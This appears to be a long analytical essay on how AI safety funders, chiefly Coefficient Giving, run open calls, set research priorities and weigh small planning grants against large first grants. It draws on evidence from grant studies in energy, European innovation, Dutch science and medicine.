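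The call was less useful for finding small projects. Coefficient Giving usually preferred to start new recipients on $200,000 to $2 million a year for one or two years. It wanted other funders to handle smaller requests, though applicants those funders had rejected could still apply. The $24,350 planning grant it had given the Center for a New American Security would have been far below the usual minimum.

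Coefficient Giving closed the call on 25 January 2026. It was excited about the applications it had funded, but wanted its staff to spend more time finding and filling critical gaps. It expected to run more governance calls but did not say when.

This makes sense if the most important projects are ones that nobody has proposed. Applications show what researchers and existing organisations already want to do. If nobody has thought of starting an organisation to investigate AI accidents, even a thousand applications may not reveal that the field lacks one. A call that has been open for a long time may also have already attracted most of the obvious candidates.

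Coefficient Giving still uses open calls for AI safety, but it now combines them with other ways of finding people. Its governance staff were already hiring recruiters to headhunt founders, according to its job advertisements. *Project Tailwind*, the call for founders that opened in September 2026, is part of a wider search that includes talent scouts, a reward for successful referrals, direct outreach and pitch days. Scouts can approach people at AI companies who would never read a foundation's website. Open calls can still reach people whom the funder's contacts don't know, partly because universities forward them to their staff. *Funding Opportunity* (2026), for example, is Arizona State University's notice about the three-tier global health call.

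Coefficient Giving cut back its plans for a call on AI for forecasting and sound reasoning after applications closed on 7 February 2026. It had planned to give $8–10 million to projects such as AI systems that predict world events or check facts, with most grants between $100,000 and $1 million. On 25 February, it announced that it was winding down its Forecasting Fund. Staff would still evaluate the proposals, but expected to fund fewer than they had planned. The announcement on the call's page didn't give a reason.

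Through no fault of their own, many applicants had lost some of their chance of a grant after doing the work of applying. The survey also lost much of its value to the funder, because the funder was leaving the field. Another donor could have used the information if the applicants had agreed to share their proposals. The governance call included a box for giving this permission, since more than 20 other philanthropists had said they were interested in hearing about grants in that area.

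Cancelled or shrunken calls may also put people off applying again. In 2015, Open Philanthropy added money to FLI's round partly because it worried that rejection might discourage talented applicants from working on AI safety at all.

The clearest published results come from a call outside AI. In 2025, Coefficient Giving invited applications from "effective giving" organisations, which raise money for highly cost-effective charities. About 40 applied, and it funded ten. The ten moved about $14 million to charities that year. After adjusting for the quality of those charities and for donations that would have happened anyway, staff estimated that each dollar of funding produced about five dollars of value. Most grantees were meeting or beating both the funder's minimum standard and its original forecasts.

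Staff also said the call had helped them map the field, compare organisations side by side, find some they would otherwise have missed and decide which grants deserved renewal. They liked it enough to plan two to four more calls in 2026. They didn't plan one for organisations that launch new charities. There were so few credible ones that an open call was unlikely to turn up strong candidates, and staff could speak to everyone in the field directly.

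These results are unusually easy to measure, because a fundraising organisation can report within a year how much it raised, and the funder can compare that with its forecast. AI safety calls have no comparable figure, but the funder can learn whether applicants did what they proposed, stayed in the field and produced work that other researchers used. FLI's 2015 recipients reported 43 peer-reviewed papers and took part in or organised 87 workshops, which shows that they were active but little more.

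### Who writes the list

Researchers who need money read a call as advice on what to study, and funders partly intend this. Mendel spends most of the working week trying to get better proposals by writing calls, pitching research ideas to promising people and steering applicants towards more ambitious plans. Calls can also influence people who never apply. One commenter on Mendel's post uses the 2025 list to help people think about which experiments to run and which skills to learn.

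A list of research areas is limited by what its writers know. Coefficient Giving acknowledged this in its 2025 call, describing its research areas as "biased toward areas that our grant evaluators have familiarity with". It didn't present them as the most important areas, and it expected its priorities to change.

In a comment on the same post, one of Mendel's colleagues thought that the team would have made fewer and less useful grants in interpretability and theory without Mendel, because the colleague knew those subjects much less well. The colleague suspected that the team was neglecting other areas of similar size because it had no one to take charge of them. On a team of three, hiring one person can therefore change which kinds of research look fundable.

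Another commenter, who had spoken with Coefficient Giving's staff three times after publishing a critical post, was harsher. This commenter thought most of its grantmakers lacked a detailed understanding of what makes alignment hard, and so rarely funded the work that people who had it considered helpful. The commenter added that most people who could explain it to the grantmakers were also asking them for money, which made a frank technical conversation difficult. Outsiders can't easily tell whether the grantmakers have missed something or have understood the arguments and disagree. But the point about conversations is a good one, and it applies to applications too, because a person writing 300 words in the hope of a grant is unlikely to use them to argue that the funder has the wrong list.

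A call that marks the funder's favourite topics is a poor measure of what researchers think is worth doing, because applicants can tailor their proposals to those topics. Suppose that 30 out of 100 applicants would choose a starred topic on their own, and another 40 could describe their work to fit one. The funder might receive 70 applications on starred topics and conclude that interest in them was more than twice as high as it really was. Open Philanthropy explicitly advised applicants considering several areas to avoid those with a dagger and, ideally, to pick one with a star.

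The areas marked with a dagger are the ones most likely to show that the rest of the list is wrong. One was conceptual research on which approaches are most promising. Another was entirely new approaches, in case none of the current ones works on AI far more capable than people, a possibility Open Philanthropy called important. A higher bar for these areas may still be reasonable, because a new theory is harder to judge than an experiment in a familiar line of work, and weak proposals for new theories are easy to write. But a funder that sets a higher bar for work it finds hard to judge will learn less about that work, and may find it just as hard to judge next time.

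Coefficient Giving partly addresses this. It expected to fund some research outside its 21 areas, and its governance call was open to exceptional proposals on other subjects and to applicants who disagreed with most of its staff. People can also send it ideas when no call is open. Outsiders also help write the lists of research areas. MATS, a programme that trains AI safety researchers, describes its placement with the funder's team in *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*. Fellows may write a section of a future call with a mentor's guidance, which usually involves a long literature review and asking many people outside the organisation for their opinions.

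These measures help only partly, because staff gave priority to applications within the 21 areas. A sensible applicant with two ideas would still send the one on the list. In September 2026, Coefficient Giving also expected to keep turning down many proposals, "even good ones", to concentrate on its most important bets, so an unsolicited idea has to compete with projects that staff already want.

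Publishing the list at least lets people argue with it. In a comment on *Research directions Open Phil wants to fund in technical AI*, a guide to the 21 areas, one reader suspected that progress on methods such as AI debate, in which models argue against each other to help a human judge, would be useless by the time AI companies seriously wanted to use them. After a discussion with other readers, the critic added a note admitting to being "at least somewhat wrong". A funder that keeps its preferences private still steers researchers through its choice of grants, but gives them less chance to object.

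A list would also matter less if it came from a smaller funder. Schmidt Sciences can favour the topics it prefers without changing the direction of the whole field. But when one organisation supplies more than half of the money, researchers whose work isn't on its list have to look for support from other funders.

### Handing the choice to other people

Some of those other funders avoid a central list by letting many people choose. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) uses temporary evaluators and individual budget holders. Manifund's donors can give their money to "regrantors", who decide independently how to spend it. A project can get funded there if one person with a budget understands it, even if everyone else thinks it is a waste of time.

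These funders also reach smaller projects. By Manifund's count, it made 234 grants in 2025, averaging roughly $26,000. SFF made 89, averaging roughly $390,000. The average AI grant in Coefficient Giving's public lists was about $1.8 million. Manifund's average grant is probably about right for a researcher who wants to test an unpopular idea for three months, but it wouldn't cover ten staff and a large computing budget.

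Because everything on Manifund is public, it is also the closest thing the field has to an open survey. Other funders can see what people are asking for and which requests donors have passed over. Nobody outside Coefficient Giving can do this with its 2025 call. But people who don't want competitors or employers to see their plans won't post there.

Decentralised funders still have preferences. Jaan Tallinn, SFF's founding donor, publishes a list of priorities that includes certifying data centres, speed limits on AI development, liability laws and off-switches. Applicants can read this list as easily as Coefficient Giving's. Having many evaluators adds little variety if they all know each other and read the same papers. SFF's approach is most useful when its evaluators know about people or subjects that the larger funder has missed.

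Lightcone Commons, which Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz both support, uses the same selection process as SFF but aims to make it less work and to run four rounds a year. If the organisers keep the questions the same, comparing rounds could show whether researchers are moving into a subject or leaving it, which a single call cannot show.

Coefficient Giving could decentralise some of its choices without giving up its calls for proposals. The commenter who thought its staff lacked technical understanding had sent them a list of about ten people who might make good grantmakers. Many of the people on the list didn't want to leave research for a full-time job at a foundation, but said they would be interested in directing part of a budget as regrantors.

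## Whether early grants find good research or only help those who win them

A funder that makes many small grants hopes that the best recipients will stand out. Suppose it makes 100, and five years later 40 of the recipients run well-funded research groups. The grants may have helped the funder identify whom to back, which is selection. They may have caused the success by giving people time and equipment they would otherwise have lacked. Or they may have worked as a signal, if other funders backed these people because a respected foundation had, without learning anything about their research.

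The funder's next step depends on which explanation is true. If small grants reveal quality, the funder should study the recipients closely before giving them more. If the money itself causes the success, it can spend less time judging people and make more small grants. If other funders are only following a signal, the first grant affects who gets money later but may not improve the research. Percy Liang's planning grant and the larger grants that followed would fit any of these three explanations.

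### Comparing applicants on either side of a cut-off

Comparing applicants who only just won a grant with those who only just lost reveals more about the grant's effect than comparing all winners with all losers, because the winners as a group were probably better to begin with. Suppose a panel ranks 11 applicants and has money for two. The second and third are probably about equally good, but only the second gets a grant. If applicants just above the cutoff do much better than those just below it, across hundreds of competitions, the grant is the likely reason. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design, because they look for a sudden jump in outcomes at the cutoff.

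The method fails if somebody can move a favoured applicant above the funding cutoff. In the American programme described below, the officials who rank the applicants don't know where the cutoff will fall, because a separate office decides how many awards to make.

Comparing applicants just above and just below the funding cut-off removes selection, but a jump in outcomes at the cut-off could still come from either the money or the signal that winning a grant sends. The method also measures the effect only on borderline applicants. The strongest applicants might have found money elsewhere, so a grant may make less difference to them.

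### Small grants to test a technology

The US Small Business Innovation Research programme funds firms in two phases. At the Department of Energy in 2013, the first phase paid up to $150,000 for about nine months of work to show that a technology was feasible. Winners could then apply for up to $1 million over two years. The economist Sabrina Howell obtained the department's confidential rankings of applicants and compared firms on either side of the cutoff for an award.

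*Financing Innovation* (Howell, 2017) found that the first grant roughly doubled a firm's chance of later raising venture capital. An earlier draft, *Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation* (Howell, 2014), reported an increase from 10% to 19%, with more than two-thirds of the effect appearing within two years. The chance of earning any revenue rose from 52% to 63%.

The department later published a fuller analysis of more than 4,500 firms in *Analysis of the U.S. Department of Energy's Energy Efficiency & Renewable Energy* (Howell, 2019). The first grant increased a firm's patents, weighted by how often later patents cited them, by about 250%. It also increased the firm's number of employees by about 19%. Younger firms benefited most, and the effect on patents fell by 20% with each previous award.

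The $1 million grant did much less for its size. It doubled citation-weighted patents, but had no statistically significant effect on employment, revenue or wages. Each second-phase competition had too few applicants for the cut-off method, so Howell compared winners with losers. That comparison would overstate the grant's effect if the winners were already better firms, yet Howell still found no significant effect on growth.

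Howell gives a likely reason in *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*, a summary for the National Bureau of Economic Research. Almost 40% of first-phase winners never applied for the second phase, and a disproportionate number of these had raised venture capital. The rules excluded firms that had changed their business strategy or were more than half owned by investors. Many of the most promising firms had therefore left before the government offered the larger sum. Something similar could happen in AI safety if the best recipients of planning grants join an AI company or find another donor before the first funder decides on a larger grant.

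The rankings suggest that it is hard to pick winners. Officials had written reviews from three outside experts for each application, yet among firms that got the same grant decision, those ranked higher did no better afterwards. AI grant investigators have a harder job in one way, since they can't wait a few years and see which projects earn revenue. But they talk to applicants at length and can ask for changes, so their judgements may be better than a ranking of written proposals.

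Howell used the same finding, that the ranks didn't predict success, to argue that the grants didn't help by signalling a firm's quality to investors. Investors could see who had won but not the ranks, so they should have learned little from a win. Howell concluded that the money helped because firms spent it on testing and prototypes, which gave investors something to judge. One winner, Oscilla Power, used its grant to test a device that generates electricity from waves, and raised $1.6 million from investors six months after the award.

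This argument depends on investors having known how little the rankings meant. Nearly all of the 30 or so venture capitalists Howell interviewed thought the grants didn't certify quality, but people aren't always aware of what impresses them. A European programme allowed a more direct test.

The European Union's SME Instrument gave small firms grants of €0.5–2.5 million. It had far more good applications than it could fund, so firms that deserved a grant but didn't get one received a certificate called the Seal of Excellence, meant to help them raise money elsewhere. Santoleri, Mina and colleagues (2022), in *The Causal Effects of R&D Grants*, studied 14,904 applications and found that the grants more than doubled a firm's chance of raising private equity. Firms that received only the seal did no better than other firms without a grant.

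This suggests that an AI safety funder shouldn't expect its praise to do much for a project it won't fund. The comparison is imperfect. About a third of applicants got the seal, so it was a weak distinction. Private investors also have their own ways of judging a product, while a donor who knows little about AI may rely much more on a specialist foundation's opinion.

The first phase of the SME Instrument was closer to a planning grant. It paid firms €50,000 to test whether a business idea was feasible, and firms could skip this phase. Santoleri and colleagues found that these grants had no effect on how firms performed, probably because they were small and paid for work far from the market. The EU agency that ran the programme has since stopped making them.

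Many AI planning grants are even smaller. If $25,000 is too little to change a researcher's career, most of a planning grant's value must come from helping the funder make a better decision. These studies compared what happened to applicants, and none measured how well the funder chose its next grants.

Howell and three colleagues also studied how much a funder gains by choosing the topic in advance. The US Air Force ran two kinds of competition at the same time. The conventional kind asked for specific technologies, such as a replacement for silver paint on aircraft, while the open kind let firms propose anything they thought the Air Force would need. Winning an open competition made the military more likely to adopt a firm's technology and investors more likely to back the firm, while winning a conventional one had no measurable effect on either.

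Part of the difference came from the open competition attracting newer kinds of firms, but it also appeared among firms that had entered both types of competition. This is some evidence against funders listing research topics in great detail. It may apply less to Coefficient Giving's 21 areas for AI safety, which were much broader than a topic like aircraft paint.

### Early grants in academic careers

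Most AI safety grantees don't sell anything, so academic researchers may be a better comparison than start-ups. *The Matthew effect in science funding* (Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2018) studies a Dutch grant programme for recent PhD graduates. The "Matthew effect" is the tendency for people who have already had success to have more of it. The early-career grant was worth €250,000, and researchers could later compete for a mid-career grant of up to €800,000.

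The table compares the two applicants ranked just above the line in each competition with the two just below it.

| Later outcome | Just missed the early grant | Just won it |
|---|---|---|
| Applied for a mid-career grant | 40% | 59% |
| Won a mid-career grant | 10% | 26% |
| Held a full professorship in 2018 | 19% | 28% |

After eight years, the narrow winners had collected more than twice as much from Dutch and European funders as the narrow losers, a difference of about €180,000, not counting the first grant. Bol and colleagues found no jump in publications or citations at the funding cutoff, so there is no sign that the winners got more money because the first grant had improved their research. The earlier award may have impressed reviewers, or the winners may have had more time to write a good second proposal.

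Some of the gap arose because narrow losers were less likely than winners to apply for a mid-career grant, though they were no more likely to have left academia or moved abroad. If they had applied as often as the winners and still succeeded one time in four, about 15% of them would have won a mid-career grant instead of 10%, which would close roughly a third of the gap. Calculated with the winners' higher success rate instead, the difference in applications explains about half.

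Researchers at the Research on Research Institute (RoRI) have since looked for the same pattern in more than 100,000 applications to 14 programmes in four countries. RoRI's *Largest study of its kind shows that the ‘Matthew effect’ in science* reports that early winners were more likely to win later, mainly because they applied more often. Reviewers didn't seem to favour them. But the effect near the funding cut-off was much smaller than in the Netherlands. About 20% of narrow winners and 18% of narrow losers went on to win later funding, a difference that could be due to chance. Most of the programmes had no fixed cut-off, so the researchers had to estimate it.

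Both studies suggest that later funding doesn't prove an early grant was well chosen. If a funder backs one of two equally good researchers and the other gives up, the funder's choice will look better than it was. The problem could be worse in AI safety, where researchers rejected by the largest funder have few other places to apply. Bol and colleagues suggest telling unsuccessful applicants how close they came, which costs almost nothing. Vincent Traag, who led the RoRI study, makes a similar suggestion.

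Applicants who got higher scores from the Dutch reviewers published more and received more citations, both before and after the competition. The reviewers could apparently recognise productive academics, whereas the American energy officials couldn't tell which start-ups would succeed. An AI safety funder might therefore be able to predict who will publish a lot, but that is less useful if it wants to know whose work will reduce the risk.

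### Planning grants in medicine

Medical funders pay for planning much more often than AI funders do, because a full clinical trial is expensive and can fail for simple reasons, such as finding too few patients. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) funds this planning through its R34 grant. According to NIH's *Planning Grant (R34)*, the grant provides up to $450,000 in direct costs over three years and should lead to an application for a full trial. Reviewers at NHLBI, the NIH institute for heart, lung and blood diseases, want to know beforehand how the applicant will decide whether the full trial is justified. NIH's R21 grant supports exploratory research with up to $275,000 over two years.

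It is hard to find out how many R34s lead to a trial, or how many R21s lead to an R01, NIH's standard large research grant. In *Fund behavioral science like the frameworks we endorse*, Beets, Pfledderer and colleagues (2022) argue that NIH should pay for more preliminary studies. They report that NIH has awarded an average of 202 R34s a year since 2003, but they don't report how many led to trials.

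A simple follow-on rate would also be easy to misread. In late 2021 an R21 was harder to win than an R01, so many people with an R21 might have won an R01 without it. NIAID's *Comparing Popular Research Project Grants*, advice from NIH's institute for infectious diseases, mentions that almost 90% of the institute's one-year "bridge" awards turned into R01s, but these awards went to people who had already come close to winning an R01.

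The success rate also depends on how success is defined. *Evaluation of a mid-career investigator career development award* followed 27 recipients of a small NIH career grant. By spring 2017, 16 (59%) had won another NIH research award and 12 (44%) had won an R01 or equivalent. Only eight (30%) had an R01 or equivalent that built on the work from the first grant.

Comparing winners with rejected applicants gives some evidence of whether a grant helped, but the evidence is weak unless the two groups fell just either side of a cut-off. *Impact of the KL2/Catalyst Medical Research Investigator Training (CMeRIT) Program* reports that 72% of the people who won places on an early-career programme at Harvard later got NIH funding, against 58% of those who were turned down. The gap in research grants was smaller, 45% against 36%, and not statistically significant. The winners may have been stronger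 candidates to begin with. The comparison also left out people who had stopped doing this kind of research, so it would miss cases where rejection drove people out of the field.

Follow-on rates also depend on how much money is available later. The success rate of NIH research project applications fell from 21.3% in 2023 to 13.0% in 2025 (NIH, 2026), so an equally useful planning grant would now look less successful. In AI safety, budgets have grown quickly, which makes recent planning grants look better than older ones.

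The most useful figures come from Britain. For *Do feasibility studies contribute to, or avoid, waste in research?*, Morgan, Hejdenberg and colleagues (2018) sent questionnaires to the leaders of 120 feasibility studies, which test whether a full trial could work. They got 89 usable replies. In 57 cases the researchers thought a full trial was feasible, in 20 they thought it wasn't, and in 12 they weren't sure. Only 15 of the 57 had so far secured money for further research. That money paid for 12 full trials and a few smaller projects. Another 17 had applied without success and were still trying.

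The feasibility studies cost about £219,000 each, or £19.5 million in total. Morgan and colleagues estimated that the 20 negative results had saved up to £20 million by preventing trials that would probably have failed. This assumes that someone would have funded all 20. Only 15 of the 38 researchers who had applied for further money had received it, and at that rate the saving would be about £9 million, less than half of what the studies cost. The calculation leaves out any improvements to the trials that went ahead. It also leaves out the delay, since a feasibility study added about three years to a process that already took about five.

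Nobody ran the 20 trials that the researchers had judged infeasible, so nobody knows how many would have worked. AI planning grants have the same gap in the evidence, because a funder that declines a project after a discouraging plan never finds out whether that was the right decision.

Researchers may also be too willing to declare their own trials feasible. *Are some feasibility studies more feasible than others?* (Morgan, Hejdenberg and colleagues, 2021) found results for 160 feasibility studies in a British trial registry. In 133 of them (83%), the researchers had concluded that a full trial was feasible. Many had not set clear criteria in advance, and some called a trial feasible only with changes so large that it would hardly be the same trial. Disappointing results may also have gone unpublished.

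If 83% is the true rate, it might be better to skip many of these studies. An average feasibility study cost about 19% as much as a full trial, so it had to prevent a useless trial about one time in five to pay for itself that way. A planning grant like Liang's, which cost about 2% as much as the grant that followed, would need to prevent a useless grant only one time in 50. Cheap planning grants can therefore be worth making even if they rarely lead a funder to refuse the larger grant.

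Early grants that are too small can produce misleading results. *Small studies, big decisions* argues that researchers short of money often deliver a treatment themselves, or test it for much less time than a full trial would. The results can look better than they would at full scale, and lead funders to expand too early. An AI researcher who can afford to test a method only on a small model could have a similar problem.

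### Running the comparison on AI safety grants

An AI safety funder could track what its rejected applicants go on to do. Open Philanthropy came close to this when it followed up the eight or so winners nearest the cut-off in the Future of Life Institute's 2015 call. A fair test would also need the same information about the eight applicants just below the cut-off.

Even then, eight applicants on each side of the line is far too few. A study would need about 90 on each side to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap as large as the Dutch one (10% against 26%), and about 6,000 on each side for a gap of 18% against 20%. In the British AI Security Institute's first alignment round, only about 40 shortlisted people or teams went without money. Funders could pool their records, as the six in the RoRI study did on a platform for sharing application data confidentially, but there are few AI safety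 funders and many look for different things.

Much of Coefficient Giving's grantmaking also doesn't produce a list of near misses, because active grantmaking has no runner-up to compare with the grantee. Discretionary grants and rolling calls are a little easier to study because staff turn some people down, but staff would need to record at the time how close each decision was.

Choosing grantees by lottery would make the comparison more reliable. Some research funders already do this for borderline applications. If an AI safety funder has money for 20 of 40 proposals that its staff can't confidently rank, it loses little by choosing at random. Any difference between the funded and unfunded groups, apart from luck, would then be an effect of the grants.

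Choosing what to measure is harder. Venture capital was a reasonable measure of success for energy firms that wanted to sell a product, but an AI safety start-up might raise money by abandoning safety for something more profitable. Later grants are a poor measure when one foundation makes most of them, since its staff may renew a grant partly because they know the recipient. A rejected applicant who takes a safety job at an AI company might do more good there than on a grant, and much of that work would be confidential.

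The main outcome, a lower chance of catastrophe, may never be visible. Funders can more easily check whether people stay in the field and produce work that others use, but that wouldn't show whether they chose the right research to fund. Waiting eight years for a clearer answer, as in the Dutch study, would do little to help a funder that expects AI to transform society before then.

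## Whether to start small or commit a large sum at once

A funder has to choose the size of a first grant long before anyone can compare the winners with the losers. The case for making it small depends on five premises:

1. The funder is uncertain whether the project deserves a large grant.
2. A small grant would reduce that uncertainty.
3. The answer could change what the funder does next.
4. Waiting for the answer costs less than making a large grant by mistake.
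5. The answer is worth the staff time that an extra grant takes.

If any of these is false, the funder should usually decide straight away, whether that means paying or declining.

### What a small grant can settle

There is a lot of uncertainty in AI safety. In the *Frequently Asked Questions* for Project Tailwind, its call for founders, Coefficient Giving warns applicants that experts disagree about fundamental assumptions and that success at avoiding a catastrophe is nearly impossible to measure. But this uncertainty is also a reason to doubt that a small grant will help, since nine months of planning won't settle such disagreements.

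A small grant helps more when the doubt is about the person or the plan. In 2015, Karnofsky wanted to be excited about the idea or the people, but not necessarily both, before making a small first grant. For the biggest grants, he thought a funder should assess both as well as it could. A planning grant suits a funder that believes in an idea and has found someone untested to try it.

References may show much of this more cheaply. *What's wrong with grantmaking* lists references and the strength of past colleagues' endorsements among the ways to check whether an applicant is the right person for a project. Calling a few references takes days and costs almost nothing. But references mostly cover work the applicant has already done, and an excellent researcher may never have hired anyone or managed a budget.

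The answer must also be able to change the decision, which is why planning had no value at a starting chance of 0.8 in the earlier worked example. Real funders can do more than pay or decline. Coefficient Giving recommends that founders spend part of a planning grant talking to people who already work on the problem, and it wants to hear from founders who decide to start a team inside an existing organisation rather than a new organisation. So even a funder that is certain the work should be done can learn from a planning grant who should lead it and where.

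How much a funder can learn from a grant also depends on how much it already knows. In 2016, when Open Philanthropy had made few AI grants, it was willing to worry less about cost-effectiveness if a grant would add to its knowledge or capacity. It has now made hundreds, and staff have seen the results of many of them, so it probably learns less about the field from a small grant today. It therefore has to justify such a grant more by what it would learn about the specific project.

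### The cost of waiting

In the worked example, planning for a $1.3 million research grant with a 30% chance of success produced a net gain of $426,000 per proposal, assuming that planning took no time.

Suppose instead that the delay reduces the project's value by a fifth. For every 100 proposals, the funder still spends $49.4 million on 38 large grants and gets 24 successes, but each success is worth $3.2 million instead of $4 million. The funder gains $27.4 million, or $274,000 per proposal, which falls to $234,000 after subtracting the cost of planning. If the delay reduces the value by about 44%, the net gain is zero.

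The funder can accept losing that much because it would otherwise have declined these proposals and gained nothing. It can accept far less when it would otherwise have made the large grant at once. With a starting chance of 50%, making the large grant at once gains $700,000 on average. Planning first adds $210,000 if it takes no time, but a delay that destroys only 13% of the value cancels that advantage.

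These percentages can be turned into months by assuming that the research loses value at a steady rate and is worth nothing once the AI it was meant to make safe arrives.

| Time until AI arrives | Delay from planning | Value lost | Planning compared with declining, 30% chance | Planning compared with paying at once, 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 3 months | 8% | +$346,000 | +$77,000 |
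| 3 years | 9 months | 25% | +$186,000 | −$190,000 |
| 3 years | 18 months | 50% | −$40,000 | −$590,000 |
| 10 years | 3 months | 2.5% | +$402,000 | +$170,000 |
| 10 years | 9 months | 7.5% | +$354,000 | +$90,000 |
| 10 years | 18 months | 15% | +$282,000 | −$30,000 |

Planning grants can therefore still be worthwhile under short timelines, the view that AI able to transform society may arrive within a few years. Short timelines make long planning a bad idea for projects the funder already likes, but planning is still worthwhile for projects the funder doubts, unless it takes up nearly half of the time left.

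Expectations at Coefficient Giving, the largest funder, have moved towards the top half of the table. In a September 2026 post, its head of AI and biosecurity grantmaking reported expecting transformative AI sooner than before, largely because of rapid progress in capabilities, the rise of coding agents, and the leading companies' revenue. The head called these projections uncertain and considered most of the work worth doing even if transformative AI takes longer. One team, which Claire Zabel set up in 2025, plans for transformative AI within a few years, while the other AI teams spread their grants across different possible dates. These teams could reasonably disagree about whether the same project needs a planning grant.

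The table overstates the delay, because an organisation that gets $10 million on its first day still has to decide what to do, hire people and find an office. A planning grant adds only the time needed for work that could have been done during the planning, plus the months the funder takes to make its second decision. But hiring is slow, and a founder whose grant covers one salary can't start it. Coefficient Giving argues that organisations need calendar time to hire and expand, so money today is worth more to them than money in two years.

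An economic model gives some support to committing early. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, considers how an AI company should divide its computing power between customers, safety research and making its models more capable. Among the constant-share rules Gan tested, committing to one before the safety technology is known loses little, unless safety work also makes the models more capable. The analogy to a foundation is loose, because Gan's company decides how much computing power to give safety as a whole, whereas a foundation also has to choose between teams that differ widely in quality.

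A mistaken large grant, however, can do damage. Karnofsky worried in 2015 that giving a lot of money to a team without a track record could lead it to build up capacity too soon. If the project then fails, the staff have spent years on it that they could have spent elsewhere.

A planning grant would not prevent every mistake. In a discussion of Coefficient Giving's hiring in May 2026, one commenter thought the funder's early grant to OpenAI (made as Open Philanthropy) looked fairly terrible in hindsight, and that AI grantmaking therefore called for care. The funder could hardly have learned from a few months of planning what OpenAI would become.

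Wasting some money should matter less if a lot more is coming. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports a projection by Coefficient Giving's chief executive that AI wealth will add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI both go public. Only some of that would go to AI safety, but a funder that expects to have more money than good projects in two years has less reason to protect its budget today.

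A crash in the AI industry would change the trade-off between starting small and committing a large sum at once. Chen asked people who know the field how likely the leading AI companies were to lose about 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One passed on a 10% estimate from Claude, Anthropic's AI model, but would have guessed higher. After a crash, a funder would regret its wasteful large grants more, but the teams it had started on planning grants might never get a second grant. A crash might also mean that AI was progressing more slowly, which would leave more time to plan.

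### Two decisions instead of one

A planning grant followed by a large one makes a funder decide twice. In 2015, Karnofsky considered time scarcer than money at Open Philanthropy, so he leaned towards fewer and larger grants, which let staff give away more with the same amount of checking. The small grants he did favour took little staff time.

Grantmakers' time has become even scarcer since. In May 2026, a Coefficient Giving staff member who was recruiting thought a new grantmaker could plausibly direct over $100 million in the first year. Even the lower estimate of $30 million is about $17,000 an hour over a 1,800-hour working year. If a $25,000 planning grant took an investigator 20 hours, they could on average have directed about $330,000 elsewhere in that time. Directing more money doesn't necessarily do more good, but planning grants that small now have to be very quick to make or lead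 to something much bigger.

The shortage is long-standing. *New roles on my team*, an earlier recruitment post, described Open Philanthropy's spending on technical AI safety as far below the level it should eventually reach. In 2026, 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* said there were still too few grantmakers. 80,000 Hours gives career advice and depends on grants itself, so it has an interest in there being more grantmakers. It says the job requires knowledge of the field, the ability to spot talent and enough strategic judgement to pick out what matters in a complicated proposal.

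Coefficient Giving had also extended its May deadline because too few people had applied, and it regularly finished hiring rounds with fewer recruits than planned. One commenter found this puzzling, given how many bright young people want such jobs, and recalled a colleague's view that the work required about six years of experience. The staff member replied that recent graduates often did well in generalist roles, but that the team could hire only a limited number of them without more experienced managers. Another commenter pointed out that the graduates given as examples had all gone to Harvard or Oxford. Part of the shortage may therefore come from where the funder looks, which is easier to change than the number of qualified people.

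The same discussion contains the best evidence on whether a funder can rely on being able to add money later. The first commenter said that Palisade, Apollo, METR, MATS and Tarbell could each use another $10 million. Another reader pointed out that Coefficient Giving had funded almost all of them, most within the past year. The staff member didn't discuss the five individually but gave several reasons why good groups still have funding gaps. One was that a group might have found a use for more money soon after its last grant, and staff couldn't reassess every grantee every few months.

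Limited staff time is a serious problem for starting small. The case for a small first grant depends on good results promptly leading to a large second one. If staff are too busy to look at the results, a successful recipient waits along with everyone else, and the funder loses time on the projects it most wanted to find. One reason to make a larger first grant is that the recipient doesn't need to seek more funding so soon.

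Active grantmaking increases competition for staff time. In May, the staff member thought there were dozens of organisations still to create, including one to publish a credible scorecard of AI companies and others to audit those companies from outside. As staff came to expect powerful AI sooner, they spent more of their time on this work, which is also why they closed their governance call.

Planning grants can save some of those hours, because a founder with nine months' pay can do interviews and write a plan that a grantmaker would otherwise have to do. Junior staff can do more of the remaining work. MATS places fellows with the technical safety team to help investigate grants and write up how important, neglected and tractable possible projects are. Small planning grants are also sensible for a new grantmaker to handle, since a mistake wastes little money. The largest funder can leave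 the smallest grants to others, such as Manifund, which can process a grant in days.

### Betting big from the start

The best-known argument against cautious giving at Open Philanthropy is Karnofsky's 2016 case for "hits-based giving". Karnofsky compared a $1 million grant that would certainly prevent 500 early deaths with another that had a 90% chance of achieving nothing and a 10% chance of preventing 5,000. Both would prevent 500 deaths on average, so a funder that cares about averages should value them equally. He suspected that the best philanthropy works like the second grant, with a few enormous successes that make up for many failures.

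Two of Karnofsky's examples were the Rockefeller Foundation's support for research on crop yields, which many people credit with starting the Green Revolution, and Katharine McCormick's funding of the early research behind the contraceptive pill. He argued that a funder seeking successes on that scale shouldn't insist on strong evidence, a high chance of success or the agreement of experts. It should learn a subject deeply, he said, and leave decisions to the person who understands it best. It should also choose to support strong leaders, with few or no conditions, over unremarkable people who will carry out the funder's own plan.

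Planning grants fit this approach badly in some ways. A funder that asks for results after nine months will tend to drop ideas that need five years to produce any. The most unusual ideas may also look worst in a written plan, because few reviewers will share the founder's view of why they matter. Karnofsky had a similar fear about Open Philanthropy, that staff might avoid grants they would find hard to justify in public.

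But hits-based giving is mainly a case for tolerating failure, and a funder can tolerate failure with small grants too. A hundred grants of $100,000 are also a bet that a few will succeed enormously. The case for large first grants also depends on whether some projects can't show their worth at small scale or would be ruined by the delay. Karnofsky's historical examples don't settle this, and he picked them because they had succeeded. *How many hits does hits-based giving get?* proposed a study of how often Open Philanthropy's own bets succeeded, which would be better evidence.

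Coefficient Giving made most of its grants above $20 million for global catastrophic risks in 2026. That September, it announced that its staff want to commit large sums from the start where they have "high conviction". It gave $160 million, its largest AI safety grant, to Resolution, a new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving that does mathematical and experimental research on alignment.

Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* explains that the group wants a large sum at once because AI companies have more resources than outside researchers and learn faster from their experiments. To keep up, Resolution wants a critical mass of excellent researchers in several connected areas, with a lot of computing power for both proofs and experiments. If this is right, a planning grant for three people would not have tested the approach, because the benefit is supposed to come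 from many researchers working closely together. Coefficient Giving is betting that one well-funded group will do work that dozens of separate projects can't, and its grant is more than four times the size of UK AISI's whole alignment fund.

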